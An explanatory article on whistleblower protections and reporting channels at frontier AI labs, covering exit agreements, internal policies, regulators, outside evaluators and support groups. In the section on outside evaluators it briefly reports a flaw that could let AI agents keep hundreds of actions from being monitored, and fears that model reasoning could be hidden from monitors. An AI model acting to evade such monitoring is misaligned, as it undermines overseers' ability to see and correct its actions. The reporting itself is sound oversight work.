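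In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) support stronger protection for whistleblowers but accept that an overly broad law could let disgruntled employees take technical secrets to competitors. Employers could also argue that people discuss problems more frankly when they don't expect the discussion to appear in the press.

These arguments justify a carefully worded non-disclosure agreement, but they do little to justify a lifelong ban on criticism based on public facts, because such criticism gives a thief or a competitor nothing useful.

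### Terms that courts will not enforce

Lawmakers have restricted these terms most in cases of sexual harassment. Under the federal Speak Out Act of 2022, courts cannot enforce a non-disclosure or non-disparagement clause about sexual harassment or assault if the worker signed it before the dispute arose. Another 2022 federal law lets workers take such claims to court even if they had earlier agreed to arbitration. Both laws still allow a worker to agree to stay silent as part of a later settlement, and neither covers other claims, such as racial discrimination, on their own.

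California's rules are broader. Since 2022, a settlement of a claim filed in court or with an agency cannot bar people from disclosing the facts of workplace harassment, discrimination or retaliation, though it can keep the amount confidential. An exit agreement cannot stop people from discussing conduct at work that they reasonably believe was unlawful. Employers must also give departing employees at least five business days to consult a lawyer. OpenAI's seven-day deadline may only just have met this requirement.

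Since October 2025, victims of crime in Britain have been able to talk to the police, lawyers and certain others who support them, even if they have signed a confidentiality clause. The Employment Rights Act 2025 includes a wider ban on clauses that silence workers about harassment and discrimination, but the ban takes effect only when ministers bring it into force.

Workers have less legal protection when they disclose trade secrets. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. It does not protect people who tell a journalist or who report a danger that breaks no law.

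California's 2025 law on frontier AI fills part of that gap. It forbids contracts that stop certain safety staff from reporting catastrophic dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers. The threshold for a catastrophic danger is high, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch note in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026). British law voids any term that would prevent a protected disclosure, and a report of danger to someone's health or safety can qualify even if nobody has broken the law.

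Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, still a bill in August 2026, would similarly protect American workers who tell the government or people inside their company about "substantial and specific" dangers. Workers could not sign those rights away, and employers could not force disputes about them into arbitration.

Even a void clause can keep workers quiet. Bullock and Arnold point out that the threat of a lawsuit may discourage a whistleblower who would probably win it. Kokotajlo feared breaking the law even though he could pay for legal advice, which supports their point. A contract that clearly lists what workers may report, and to whom, would help them more than a right they have to find in a statute.

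### What the labs use in 2026

Outsiders know the labs' current terms only partly, mostly from company statements and press reports. OpenAI's January 2026 policy recognises protected disclosures, and the company has not publicly withdrawn its 2024 promises. That month it also moved from profit units to standard restricted stock, according to the National Law Review's *Musk v. Altman and the New Economics of AI Executive Compensation* (2026). Once OpenAI is listed and any waiting period has ended, former employees should be able to sell their shares without an invitation, which would remove much of the company's power over them.

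Anthropic grants stock options and, increasingly, restricted stock. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in July 2024 that the company had never tied non-disparagement to vested equity, but had routinely included such terms in severance agreements and some contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic was removing them, would not enforce the old ones against people raising safety concerns, and would let anyone who had signed one say so. The company later wrote a similar promise into its safety policy. The policy still allowed non-disparagement clauses that did not block safety concerns, so a departing employee may have less protection when complaining about a bullying manager than when raising a concern about a model.

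The main known restriction at Google DeepMind is on changing jobs. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some of its staff in Britain had non-competes of up to a year, during which the company kept paying them. Google said it used non-competes selectively to protect its legitimate interests. The pay is generous, but a year is a long time to be away from a field that changes this fast. In 2019 Google stopped requiring employees to arbitrate disputes, after staff around the world walked out over its handling of sexual harassment.

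xAI's terms are the least well known. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took over xAI in February 2026. TechCrunch reported in 2024 that SpaceX could buy back vested shares for nothing from people it dismissed for cause, and could bar people who broke its policies from share sales. There is no public information on whether xAI's staff hold their shares on the same terms.

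## How reports are handled inside an organisation

Most whistleblowers tell their employer before anyone outside. About three quarters of the people who received SEC rewards in 2021 had first raised the matter inside their company, according to AIWI's *AI Companies*. James Ball, a journalist who covered the Snowden leaks, writes in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that almost all the whistleblowers he has worked with tried an official channel before going to the press.

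Reporting a problem internally first makes sense, because senior managers may not know about it and can often fix it faster than a regulator could. But it also carries a risk of retaliation. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) reports that 95 per cent of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved someone who had reported internally first. The figure is less alarming than it sounds, because most people report internally first anyway, and an employer can't punish someone for a report to a regulator if it doesn't know about the report.

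### From the first report to the outcome

Suppose an engineer at a lab believes that a team leader told colleagues to leave failed tests out of a safety report. The engineer might tell a manager, the personnel department or a hotline. A busy manager may take the remark for grumbling and write nothing down. If the engineer later gets a bad review, they have no proof that they complained.

Sometimes nobody responds to a report. In 2021 an employee of the Chinese technology company Alibaba said the company had ignored her internal complaints of sexual assault by her manager and a client. Alibaba acted after her account spread on its internal network and on social media. It fired the manager, and three months later it fired her, accusing her of spreading false information, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). A vice-president who had resigned over the case denied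 ignoring her complaint and sued her for defamation.

When a report arrives, someone has to decide what kind of complaint it is. OpenAI treats an intentional breach of its safety rules as misconduct, but it also lists "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework", its rules for severe risks, as an example of a safety concern, which gets only a review. If an engineer reports a team leader for breaking the rules, the classification may depend on whether the leader meant to break them. The engineer probably doesn't know that, and finding out is one reason to investigate.

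The choice of investigator matters most. OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest and then usually assigns a misconduct case to its compliance, employee relations or security staff, or to the lawyers who work with security. That may be good enough for a complaint about a team leader, but if the complaint is about the chief executive, all of these investigators ultimately work for the accused. Even an honest investigator in that position may put off an awkward interview or accept the first plausible explanation.

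Company lawyers who handle a report have a conflict of interest, because their duty is to the company. In the United States, they normally tell employees this at the start of an interview, and add that the company can decide later whether to disclose what was said. If an employee is dismissed and sues, the same legal department may defend the company and argue that lawyer-client confidentiality covers the interview notes. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) points out that OpenAI gives no assurance that it won't make this argument.

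The National Whistleblower Center, a nonprofit, goes further and advises insiders generally to avoid internal channels, especially those run by a legal department. Its leader, Stephen Kohn, is a whistleblowers' lawyer and mostly meets people whose internal reports went badly. His advice probably suits a report about fraud by executives better than one about a colleague's rude emails.

Companies can also hire an outside investigator, as DeepMind did over the complaints about Suleyman. The investigator does not share a boss with the accused, but the company still pays the fee, sets the questions and usually decides who may read the findings. A nonprofit with ten staff may have no other option, because everyone there works for the founder.

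An investigator who interviews the team leader before copying the test logs gives the team leader a chance to delete them, so the order of these steps can decide the result. Witnesses who depend on the team leader for their next promotion may be vague. An investigator who can't interpret the logs has to ask an expert, who in a small field may well be a friend of the accused. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its investigators can consult its AI experts while hiding details of the case from them.

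The investigator then decides whether anyone broke a rule. Employers often ask whether a breach is more likely than not, though OpenAI's policy gives no standard of proof. If only two people heard the instruction and they disagree about it, the investigator may have to find that the evidence is inconclusive. Colleagues can easily mistake that for a finding that the engineer lied. OpenAI protects anyone who reasonably believed that misconduct may have occurred, even if they were wrong.

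At OpenAI the investigator discusses the findings with HR and then goes to "the appropriate manager for alignment on outcome and any disciplinary action". That manager therefore has a say in the consequences, but may need the team leader to finish the next model. Even after any discipline, someone still has to put the missing tests back in the safety report and decide whether the launch can go ahead.

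The last step is to tell the person who made the report the outcome and to watch for retaliation. OpenAI may contact people 30 to 45 days after it closes certain types of case, such as harassment or discrimination. Retaliation can come much later, for instance at the next annual review. The Future of Life Institute looks for at least 12 months of monitoring, and none of the nine companies it assessed got any points for it. Only Google got any credit for letting people appeal.

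### OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy

OpenAI's current policy, dated 12 January 2026, covers employees, interns, agents, the extended workforce and anyone else who provides services to the company. The list omits former employees, whom OpenAI promises to protect only in its appendix for the European Union, where the law requires it. This gap is odd after the dispute over exit agreements, since people often feel free to raise a problem only once they have left.

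The policy covers workplace conduct, business practices and the safety of the company's technology. Misconduct includes fraud, bullying, privacy breaches and unsafe working conditions, but excludes "purely interpersonal issues" unless they break a law or a policy. That exclusion is reasonable because investigators can't settle every quarrel, but a manager accused of bullying can easily use it as a defence by calling the matter a personality clash.

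OpenAI workers can report misconduct to a manager, HR, the compliance team, the legal team, security investigators or the Integrity Line. OpenAI says the line has run around the clock since April 2024 and lets the company ask questions of someone who reports anonymously without learning who they are. The company prefers people to raise safety concerns in ordinary meetings about research and launches, because it says such concerns need a lot of context. Anyone uneasy about that can go to the compliance team or use the Integrity Line.

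OpenAI also asks employees who disagree with a decision to consider whether colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and real debate. If they did, OpenAI says, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". Most disputes about model safety are probably honest disagreements, but a nervous junior employee could read this guidance as advice to drop the matter.

After reviewing a safety concern, the compliance team can close it or pass it to senior leaders, an internal safety advisory group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. In its review, the team checks whether the right people are deciding with enough information. The emails two employees sent to executives before the Hugging Face breach show how weak that test is. The executives had been warned and chose to continue, so a reviewer could have concluded that the right people had made an informed decision.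 The board committee might have asked harder questions, but under the policy, the compliance team decides whether the committee hears about a case.

OpenAI also aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days and, barring unusual circumstances, to give an update within 30 days. A person who raises a safety concern is notified once the review is over, but the policy sets no deadline for that.

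Workers may go to an outside authority, including Congress, without telling OpenAI first, but the policy lists leaks to the media as misconduct. It also classes taking documents out of the company's systems as theft "unless protected by law". An engineer who forwards the failed tests to a private email account for safekeeping could therefore be investigated. The security staff who may investigate a worker's complaint probably also look for leakers.

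OpenAI described its rules as more protective in its answers to the Future of Life Institute. The institute asked whether OpenAI protects disclosures to outsiders, such as regulators, accredited journalists and civil-society groups, when internal channels fail. OpenAI chose the answer "full", but its explanatory note mentioned only government agencies.

### What changed from the 2024 version

OpenAI was the first frontier lab to publish such a policy, in October 2024, a few months after the row over its exit agreements. The new version is 13 pages long, up from three. According to AIWI, the original already had an anonymous line with two-way messages, covered contractors and banned retaliation.

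AIWI's main objection in 2024 was that OpenAI's legal team controlled the process. Compliance now coordinates it, but AIWI could not tell how independent that team is of the lawyers, HR and executives. The separate route for safety concerns, the follow-up checks and the rules for particular countries are new. The deadlines are also new, since OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute in late 2025 that it had none.

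AIWI judged that the revision dealt at least partly with 8 of its 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI said it was already rewriting the policy when AIWI's comments arrived, so it is unclear how much they influenced the revision. The policy still provides no way to appeal. Outside the EU appendix, OpenAI doesn't promise to ask for a reporter's consent before sharing their identity more widely. AIWI also doubts that employees could enforce the promise not to retaliate, because most American technology workers have contracts that let their employer dismiss them without giving a reason.

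### Anthropic's policy on breaches of its safety framework

Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. It covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Harassment, fraud and other misconduct come under a broader internal policy that outsiders can't read.

Anonymous reports at Anthropic go through NAVEX, a company that sells reporting hotlines. In the December version, as AIWI described it, they then went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders. Reports about Kaplan himself went to the company's president. Someone in that role will understand a technical complaint better than an ordinary HR investigator would. But the officer is also responsible for making the framework work, so a report that the company has breached it is partly a report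 about the officer's performance. Sending such reports to a board member would avoid this conflict of interest.

An update in February 2026 added more channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. The informal option is sensible because it would let our engineer check whether the rules required those tests to appear in the report before accusing anyone.

A written framework gives the investigator a definite standard for judging a complaint, unlike OpenAI's broad category of safety concerns. But the company can rewrite the framework, and an employee who thinks the new version is dangerously lax has no breach to report. The Future of Life Institute criticised Anthropic for weakening its commitments to pause development in version 3.0 of its framework, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that the company had reached version 3.4 by July 2026.

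### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy of its own. When the Future of Life Institute asked in late 2025, the company said its policy was public and pointed to Google's code of conduct, adding that several internal policies also applied. The code describes channels for reporting, bans retaliation and covers the extended workforce, but outsiders cannot tell from it how an investigation works.

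Meta keeps its main whistleblower policy internal and publishes a summary in its code of conduct, along with its harassment policy. It is also writing a procedure for reports of catastrophic risk or breaches of its AI safety framework. Employees will be able to report anonymously, and every report will reach an internal governance group, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk. A worried researcher is most likely to be complaining about the chief AI officer, so Meta would do well to add an exception for reports about that officer.

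xAI publishes the least of the five. It told the institute in late 2025 that its policy covered violations of law, while the other labs that answered also listed breaches of their safety frameworks and credible dangers that break no rule. xAI allowed anonymous reports but specified no technical measures to protect the reporter's identity. It did not respond to the 2026 survey.

The table gives the Future of Life Institute's average scores, out of 10, for the quality of each company's policy. The earlier scores come from its *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025).

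| Lab | Public policy | Who receives safety reports | Published deadlines | Score, late 2025 | Score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, for misconduct and safety concerns | Compliance team | For misconduct: 2 business days to acknowledge, 30 days to update | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Anthropic | Only for breaches of its safety framework | Responsible Scaling Officer (December 2025 version) | None found | 4.7 | 5.7 |
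| Google DeepMind | No, only Google's code of conduct | Not public | None found | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Meta | No, only a code of conduct and harassment policy | Planned: governance group, chief AI officer and director of alignment and risk | None found | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | No | Managers, lawyers or HR, by its own account | None found | 1.0 | 1.0 |

### How much the ratings can tell

The Future of Life Institute marks each company on 29 items, from anonymous messaging to protection for investigators. It relies on public documents and the companies' own survey answers, and gives zero where it has no information. A company's score can therefore rise because it has improved its policy or only because it has answered the survey. Meta did not answer the survey in 2025, and its score more than doubled after it did so in 2026. Its mark for the range of people its policy protects rose from 2 to 10.

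Some of the marks are hard to explain. The institute gave OpenAI full marks for two-way anonymous messaging in late 2025 and zero in July 2026, although OpenAI's new policy describes such a system. With full marks for messaging, OpenAI's average would be about 5.6, and the top three labs would be almost level. The institute also gave OpenAI 10 for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, but AIWI could not find one in the policy. OpenAI had said in the survey that people could report to a board member, and the institute may have relied on that.

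AIWI's ratings are simpler. A company reaches Level 0 by saying it has a policy, Level 1 by publishing the policy and Level 2 by publishing evidence of how well it works. AIWI stresses that it rates only transparency, so a company could publish a terrible policy and still reach Level 1. Neither organisation's scores measure how often a report leads to a fix, or how often the person who made it suffers for it.

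The ratings are part of AIWI's "Publish Your Policies" campaign, which began in July 2025 with more than 35 signatories, including academics, lawyers and former lab employees. At the time, five of the six companies it targeted had not published a policy. Anthropic later published its policy, leaving four companies that had not: Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral.

AIWI argues that a whistleblowing policy contains no trade secrets, so a company loses nothing by publishing it. Karl Koch, who founded AIWI, told Transformer that one company, which he would not name, had responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. Alphabet and Meta did not answer Transformer's questions about whether they would publish their policies. Publishing a policy also commits a company to much less than a legal duty would, and The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others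 have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. Anthropic did publicly support the California law that passed in 2025.

### California's requirement for an anonymous channel

That law requires large frontier developers, defined partly by annual revenue above $500 million, to run a reasonable internal process for anonymous reports from employees. An employee who makes a report must believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's rules on frontier AI.

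The company must then update the person every month on its investigation and what it has done in response. To do this, it needs a way to message people who report anonymously, which a suggestion box or one-way web form doesn't provide.

Officers and directors must receive the reports and the company's responses at least every quarter, except for those accused in a report. Employers must also tell staff about their rights, for example through an annual written notice that each employee acknowledges, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025).

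The quarterly briefing may be the most useful of these duties. Directors who have received a warning in writing can't later claim that nobody told them, and a manager who wants to suppress a report knows that the board will see it. But the law doesn't require an independent investigator, and it doesn't require the board to act or the company to publish how many reports it gets.

The duty also protects only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the most serious risks, which leaves out most staff and nearly all contract workers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the protections apply only to people whose employment contracts come under California law. They would not normally cover a researcher at Google DeepMind's London headquarters.

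OpenAI's anonymous line is open to more people than the employees the law covers, which AIWI praised. But its published policy does not mention monthly updates, quarterly briefings or the annual notice. The law applies regardless, so the company may do all three, but an employee who reads only the policy would not know to expect them. OpenAI says a safety review is not a formal investigation, but that probably doesn't excuse it from giving updates, because the law also covers the actions a company takes in response to a report.

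### What staff know, and what labs publish about results

AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier labs and found that many did not know about or understand their company's reporting system. One respondent to its anonymous survey felt uncomfortable even asking about it. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation" after an official report. According to at least one former insider, managers automatically learned who had attended whistleblowing training. If so, this would discourage the people who most need the training from attending.

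AIWI doesn't say how many people it spoke to, so it is unclear how common this distrust is. The labs could easily find out by asking their own staff. The Future of Life Institute suggests an anonymised survey in which at least 70 per cent of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear, but its record of the labs' reporting cultures includes no such result from any lab.

No frontier lab regularly publishes how many reports it receives or what happens to them. The institute gave all nine companies in its July 2026 index a score of zero for measuring whether their reporting systems work. Anthropic has come closest, by promising internal and external reviews of whether it follows its reporting policy. It also once informally gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, some information about the use of its reporting channel.

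Companies elsewhere commonly publish such figures. The institute names Microsoft, Siemens and Volkswagen among those that do, and AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54 per cent did. According to AIWI, Volkswagen published its policy after a scandal, so companies may be open for reasons other than a good record.

A 2020 George Washington University study, also cited by AIWI, examined nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American companies and found that those with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and serious lawsuits. This gives labs some reason not to treat a high number of reports as a bad sign, although the reports may not be the cause, since well-run companies may both attract more reports and break fewer laws. Still, almost no reports at a lab with thousands of employees is probably more worrying than a few dozen. The most useful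 figure would be how many of the people who made a report still work there a year later.

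## Reporting to regulators, evaluators, journalists and support groups

A worker who gets no useful answer inside the organisation, or who never trusted its hotline, can report to someone outside. Each agency accepts only certain kinds of complaint. Its deadline usually keeps running while the employer investigates, so an employee who waits for the internal result can lose the right to complain.

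### Agencies and tribunals for workplace harm

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) takes complaints of discrimination, harassment over characteristics such as race or sex, and retaliation for objecting to either. Workers have 180 days to file, or 300 days in states such as California that enforce a similar law. The agency notifies the employer within 10 days, so complaints are not anonymous. Another person or group can file on a worker's behalf, but in a small team the employer will probably guess who the worker is.

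An EEOC investigation takes about 10 months on average. The agency received 88,531 complaints in the 2024 fiscal year and filed 111 lawsuits. Most people who want to go to court therefore have to file their own lawsuit, within 90 days of getting the agency's notice that they may sue.

The main federal law on race and sex discrimination covers only employers with at least 15 employees. The average AI safety organisation has nine or ten people, so many staff at these organisations can't take such complaints to the EEOC. Those who work in California can go to the state's Civil Rights Department, which handles discrimination at employers with five or more employees and harassment, including harassment of contractors, at employers of any size. Workers have three years to file. They can also skip the investigation by asking for an immediate right to sue, and then have a year to go to court.

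The National Labor Relations Board handles complaints against employers who punish workers for acting together over pay or conditions, even if only two workers are involved and they have no union. Workers have six months to file a complaint, and the board usually decides within 7 to 14 weeks whether it has merit. The board doesn't protect supervisors or genuine freelancers, so many of the people who grade AI models' answers aren't covered.

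Workers in California can file claims for unpaid wages with the state's Labor Commissioner, usually within three years, and complaints of retaliation within one. The commissioner can order an employer to pay, but few data labellers living on $15 an hour can wait as long as a decision typically takes. In 2024 the state auditor found that wage claims took a median of 854 days to decide, when the law allows 135.

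California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, accepts anonymous complaints and keeps the names of other complainants confidential. It must begin investigating a serious hazard within three working days, and it generally has six months from a violation to penalise the employer. But its inspectors know much more about falls and chemicals than about how viewing abuse images for hours affects annotators.

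British workers take most disputes to an employment tribunal, after contacting Acas, the public conciliation service. The traditional deadline is three months less one day. The Employment Rights Act 2025 extends it to six months once ministers bring that change into force, so it is safest to work to the shorter limit. Someone who says they lost their job for whistleblowing has seven days to ask the tribunal to keep their pay going until the hearing. Tribunals can award compensation, but they sit in public and normally name both sides, and a contested case can easily take more than a year.

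Charity regulators are best suited to complaints about a nonprofit's founder or board. The Charity Commission, which received the complaint about the Alan Turing Institute, can open an inquiry and remove trustees. In the United States, a state attorney general has similar powers, and the tax authority takes complaints about misuse of a charity's money. None of them will recover an employee's wages, and regulators tend not to act on bad management unless it puts the charity's money, purpose or beneficiaries at risk. The effective altruism movement's Community Health team can intervene in less serious cases, but it has no legal powers.

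### Regulators for safety concerns

California's attorney general can act on the widest range of safety concerns about frontier labs. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for lab staff, explain that the state's 2025 law makes a large developer's published safety framework legally binding, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. An employee who can show that the company skipped a test it had promised to run is therefore reporting a breach of the law, and doesn't have to prove that the model is dangerous.

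State law requires the attorney general's whistleblower hotline to keep a caller's identity confidential during its first review. The caller may lose that confidentiality if the case goes to court and the state needs a witness. The attorney general has no deadline for acting and, unlike the employer, does not have to send monthly updates.

The office has shown that it will sue a large lab. Its November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI cites the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. How much the office relies on reports from staff is less clear. From January 2027 the attorney general must publish an anonymised annual summary of employees' reports, which should give the first official count.

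A California law requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to take reports of critical safety incidents from the public as well as from developers, who must report them within 15 days. Contractors can therefore report incidents there, though most would lack the law's protection against retaliation.

The European AI Office, which enforces the European Union's rules on general-purpose AI, opened an online whistleblower tool in November 2025. People who work with a model's developer can use it to report suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act, anonymously if they wish, and can answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. According to Kodama and Chen, enforcement of the rules was due to begin in August 2026. Employees whose contracts come under EU law were due to gain enforceable protection from retaliation the same month. A researcher in San Francisco can also send a report, but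 would have to rely on American law for protection if the employer found out.

The AI Office does not appear to have published how many reports it has received or how long it takes to handle them. Britain has no comparable AI law, so staff at Google DeepMind's London headquarters have to find an existing regulator whose duties cover their concern, such as the data protection authority for a privacy breach.

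The SEC takes reports that a company misled investors. When Anthropic and OpenAI go public, they will have to make many more formal statements about risk, and employees can compare those statements with what happens at work. The SEC accepts anonymous tips, but an anonymous tipster who wants a reward must file through a lawyer. The agency received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 fiscal year, more than half of them from two people.

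Employees can't count on a reward from the SEC. It pays whistleblowers only in cases where penalties exceed $1 million, and claimants have 90 days to apply once it announces an eligible case. Cases often take years, and the agency tells whistleblowers very little in the meantime. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), an update from a law firm that advises companies, reports that the SEC awarded only $60 million in the 2025 fiscal year, down from about $255 million the year before. By March 2026 the current SEC leadership had brought only one AI-related fraud case, although AI was among its stated priorities.

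The US Justice Department has run a reward programme for reports of corporate crime since 2024. It pays only for information that the government doesn't already have, and a company can seek to avoid prosecution by reporting itself within 120 days of an internal complaint. As Debevoise points out, this encourages employees to go to prosecutors before telling the company. But most safety concerns don't involve a crime, so few lab workers are likely to face that choice.

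### Outside evaluators

A worried researcher might much rather talk to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, than to a government lawyer. METR's staff know how a safety test can go wrong, and in 2026 some of them began working inside the labs.

Anthropic has given METR the most access. Under an arrangement announced on 15 October 2026, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) justifies this access on the grounds that much of the evidence on safety is too sensitive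 to publish, so evaluators see it and share their conclusions.

Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (a model's internal design) from METR. It has ordinary commercial and legal reasons for this, but the exclusions could matter a great deal to someone with a concern. If company lawyers investigated an employee's complaint, their notes are probably privileged, so METR can't read them. Some researchers also fear that new architectures will hide a model's reasoning from the people who monitor it. Anthropic's staff are supposed to share information with METR, but not about architecture, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

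Access to staff gives outsiders information they could not get otherwise. For a report published on 5 November, METR interviewed Anthropic employees and ran informal polls on Slack, the company's internal chat system. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. People may well overestimate their own productivity.

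OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, described a pilot run there from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and talk to some technical staff but had an escort on site. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the evaluators found a flaw that could have let AI agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. Only a broad summary of the findings was made public, while OpenAI received a 61-page report. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI said the findings had helped it strengthen its safeguards.

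On 16 November OpenAI announced further assessments by the research groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Altman had promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's Slack, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for such assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

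Apollo's terms restrict how a would-be whistleblower at OpenAI can talk to its evaluators. A team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, Boise State Public Radio reports. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

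Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can, however, disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. The blogger Zvi quotes both terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. This restriction on publishing is defensible, because a half-understood remark over lunch shouldn't become a published finding. But OpenAI would hear about an employee's warning before the public did, and might easily work out who gave it.

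Zvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. An employee who reported a broken commitment to the evaluators would therefore be raising something they were not assigned to check.

Talking to an evaluator is also not the same as making a protected disclosure. California's frontier AI law does not name METR as a recipient of such disclosures. METR discloses that it has a small contract to advise the European AI Office, but this does not make it an authority. Staff whose employer invites them to talk to METR have permission to do so, within limits the employer sets.

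OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 may involve the limits of such permission. OpenAI suspected them of leaking to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher who had worked on METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face breach. It said they broke clear rules on sensitive information and that it did not dismiss them for raising concerns. All three deny sharing anything confidential, and Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to the press. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, said OpenAI had authorised him to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt. Another, Tomek Korbak, told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. He wants clear rules for dealing with auditors.

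The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that labs allow private interviews with staff. That would help, but employees would still need a written promise that they won't be punished for what they say. Until labs offer one, an employee would be wise to get written permission that names the evaluator and the permitted subjects.

The labs choose their evaluators, which limits the evaluators' independence. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses a lot of free access to their models. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI for often approving the individual members of the assessment teams. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

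### Journalists

Journalists will look at almost anything of public interest, including dangers that break no law. They can't order a lab to do anything, but publicity sometimes prompts regulators to act when they had not been paying attention, as happened with the footage from Meta's smart glasses. A story can appear within days or take months, and the source has no control over the headline.

Sources should agree terms with a reporter before they say anything sensitive. "Off the record" usually means that the reporter won't publish the information, while "on background" usually means that the reporter can publish it without the source's name. Reporters use both phrases loosely, so it is safer to spell out what they may print and how they will describe the source. A description such as "a member of the safety team" may narrow the source to a handful of people. Reporters accept anonymous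 tips, but they seldom rely on one until they know who sent it or have confirmed it elsewhere.

A promise of confidentiality also has to bind the reporter's editors. In 1982 Dan Cohen, who was working on a political campaign in Minnesota, gave reporters documents about an opposing candidate in return for a promise not to name him. Editors at two newspapers overruled their reporters and printed his name, and he lost his job the same day. The US Supreme Court decided in 1991 that the constitution did not stop him from suing. He won $200,000, but it took him nine years in court.

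Reporters who promise a source anonymity may still come under legal pressure to identify them. California's constitution protects reporters from punishment for contempt if they refuse to name a source, but no federal statute does the same. British courts can order disclosure when they consider it necessary for justice, national security or the prevention of crime.

An employer may be able to identify a journalist's source without the journalist's help. Within weeks of a September 2026 story in The Information about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, OpenAI opened a leak investigation and asked staff to unlock their personal phones, according to The Wall Street Journal. American law seldom protects private-sector employees who go straight to the press.

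### Support groups and lawyers

Support groups can help a worker choose between these recipients. AIWI takes messages through the encrypted services Signal and Proton Mail, and through a form on the Tor network, which hides where a message came from. Its Third Opinion service lets insiders ask independent experts a question without giving their names or sharing confidential material. This suits someone who isn't sure whether a worrying test result is a problem, which is probably common among junior staff.

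AIWI also runs a research survey of lab employees with Coventry University, but filling it in doesn't report anything to anyone. The survey page includes a promise of "no metadata collection", yet its FAQ describes monitoring "metadata on survey completion" to catch fake responses. The two statements may refer to different kinds of data, but AIWI should explain the difference because it is asking frightened people to trust it.

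Psst, a nonprofit covered in a Rest of World interview, is for people who have seen something troubling but don't want to act alone. They can leave information in its encrypted "digital safe", and its lawyers look for others with matching accounts. A second person may never come forward, so a sole witness might miss an agency's deadline while waiting.

The Signals Network, which the entrepreneur Gilles Raymond founded in 2017, gives whistleblowers legal advice, psychological care, safe housing and help with the press. It supported Daniel Motaung, the moderator who sued Meta and Sama in Kenya. It can't take every case, and it is most useful to people who have already gone public.

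All three groups are nonprofits that depend on grants and donations. Much of the money in AI safety comes from people who made their fortunes in technology, so a worker might reasonably ask a group like this whether its donors hold shares in the worker's employer. None of the three can order an investigation, guarantee a job or give a report legal protection.

Legal privilege normally protects what a client tells a lawyer when seeking legal advice, whereas a court might order a nonprofit adviser who isn't a lawyer to hand over notes. Kodama and Chen recommend seeing a lawyer even before using an internal channel, and note that many whistleblowing lawyers offer free consultations. They suggest finding one through the US House of Representatives' list of support organisations or AIWI's contact hub.

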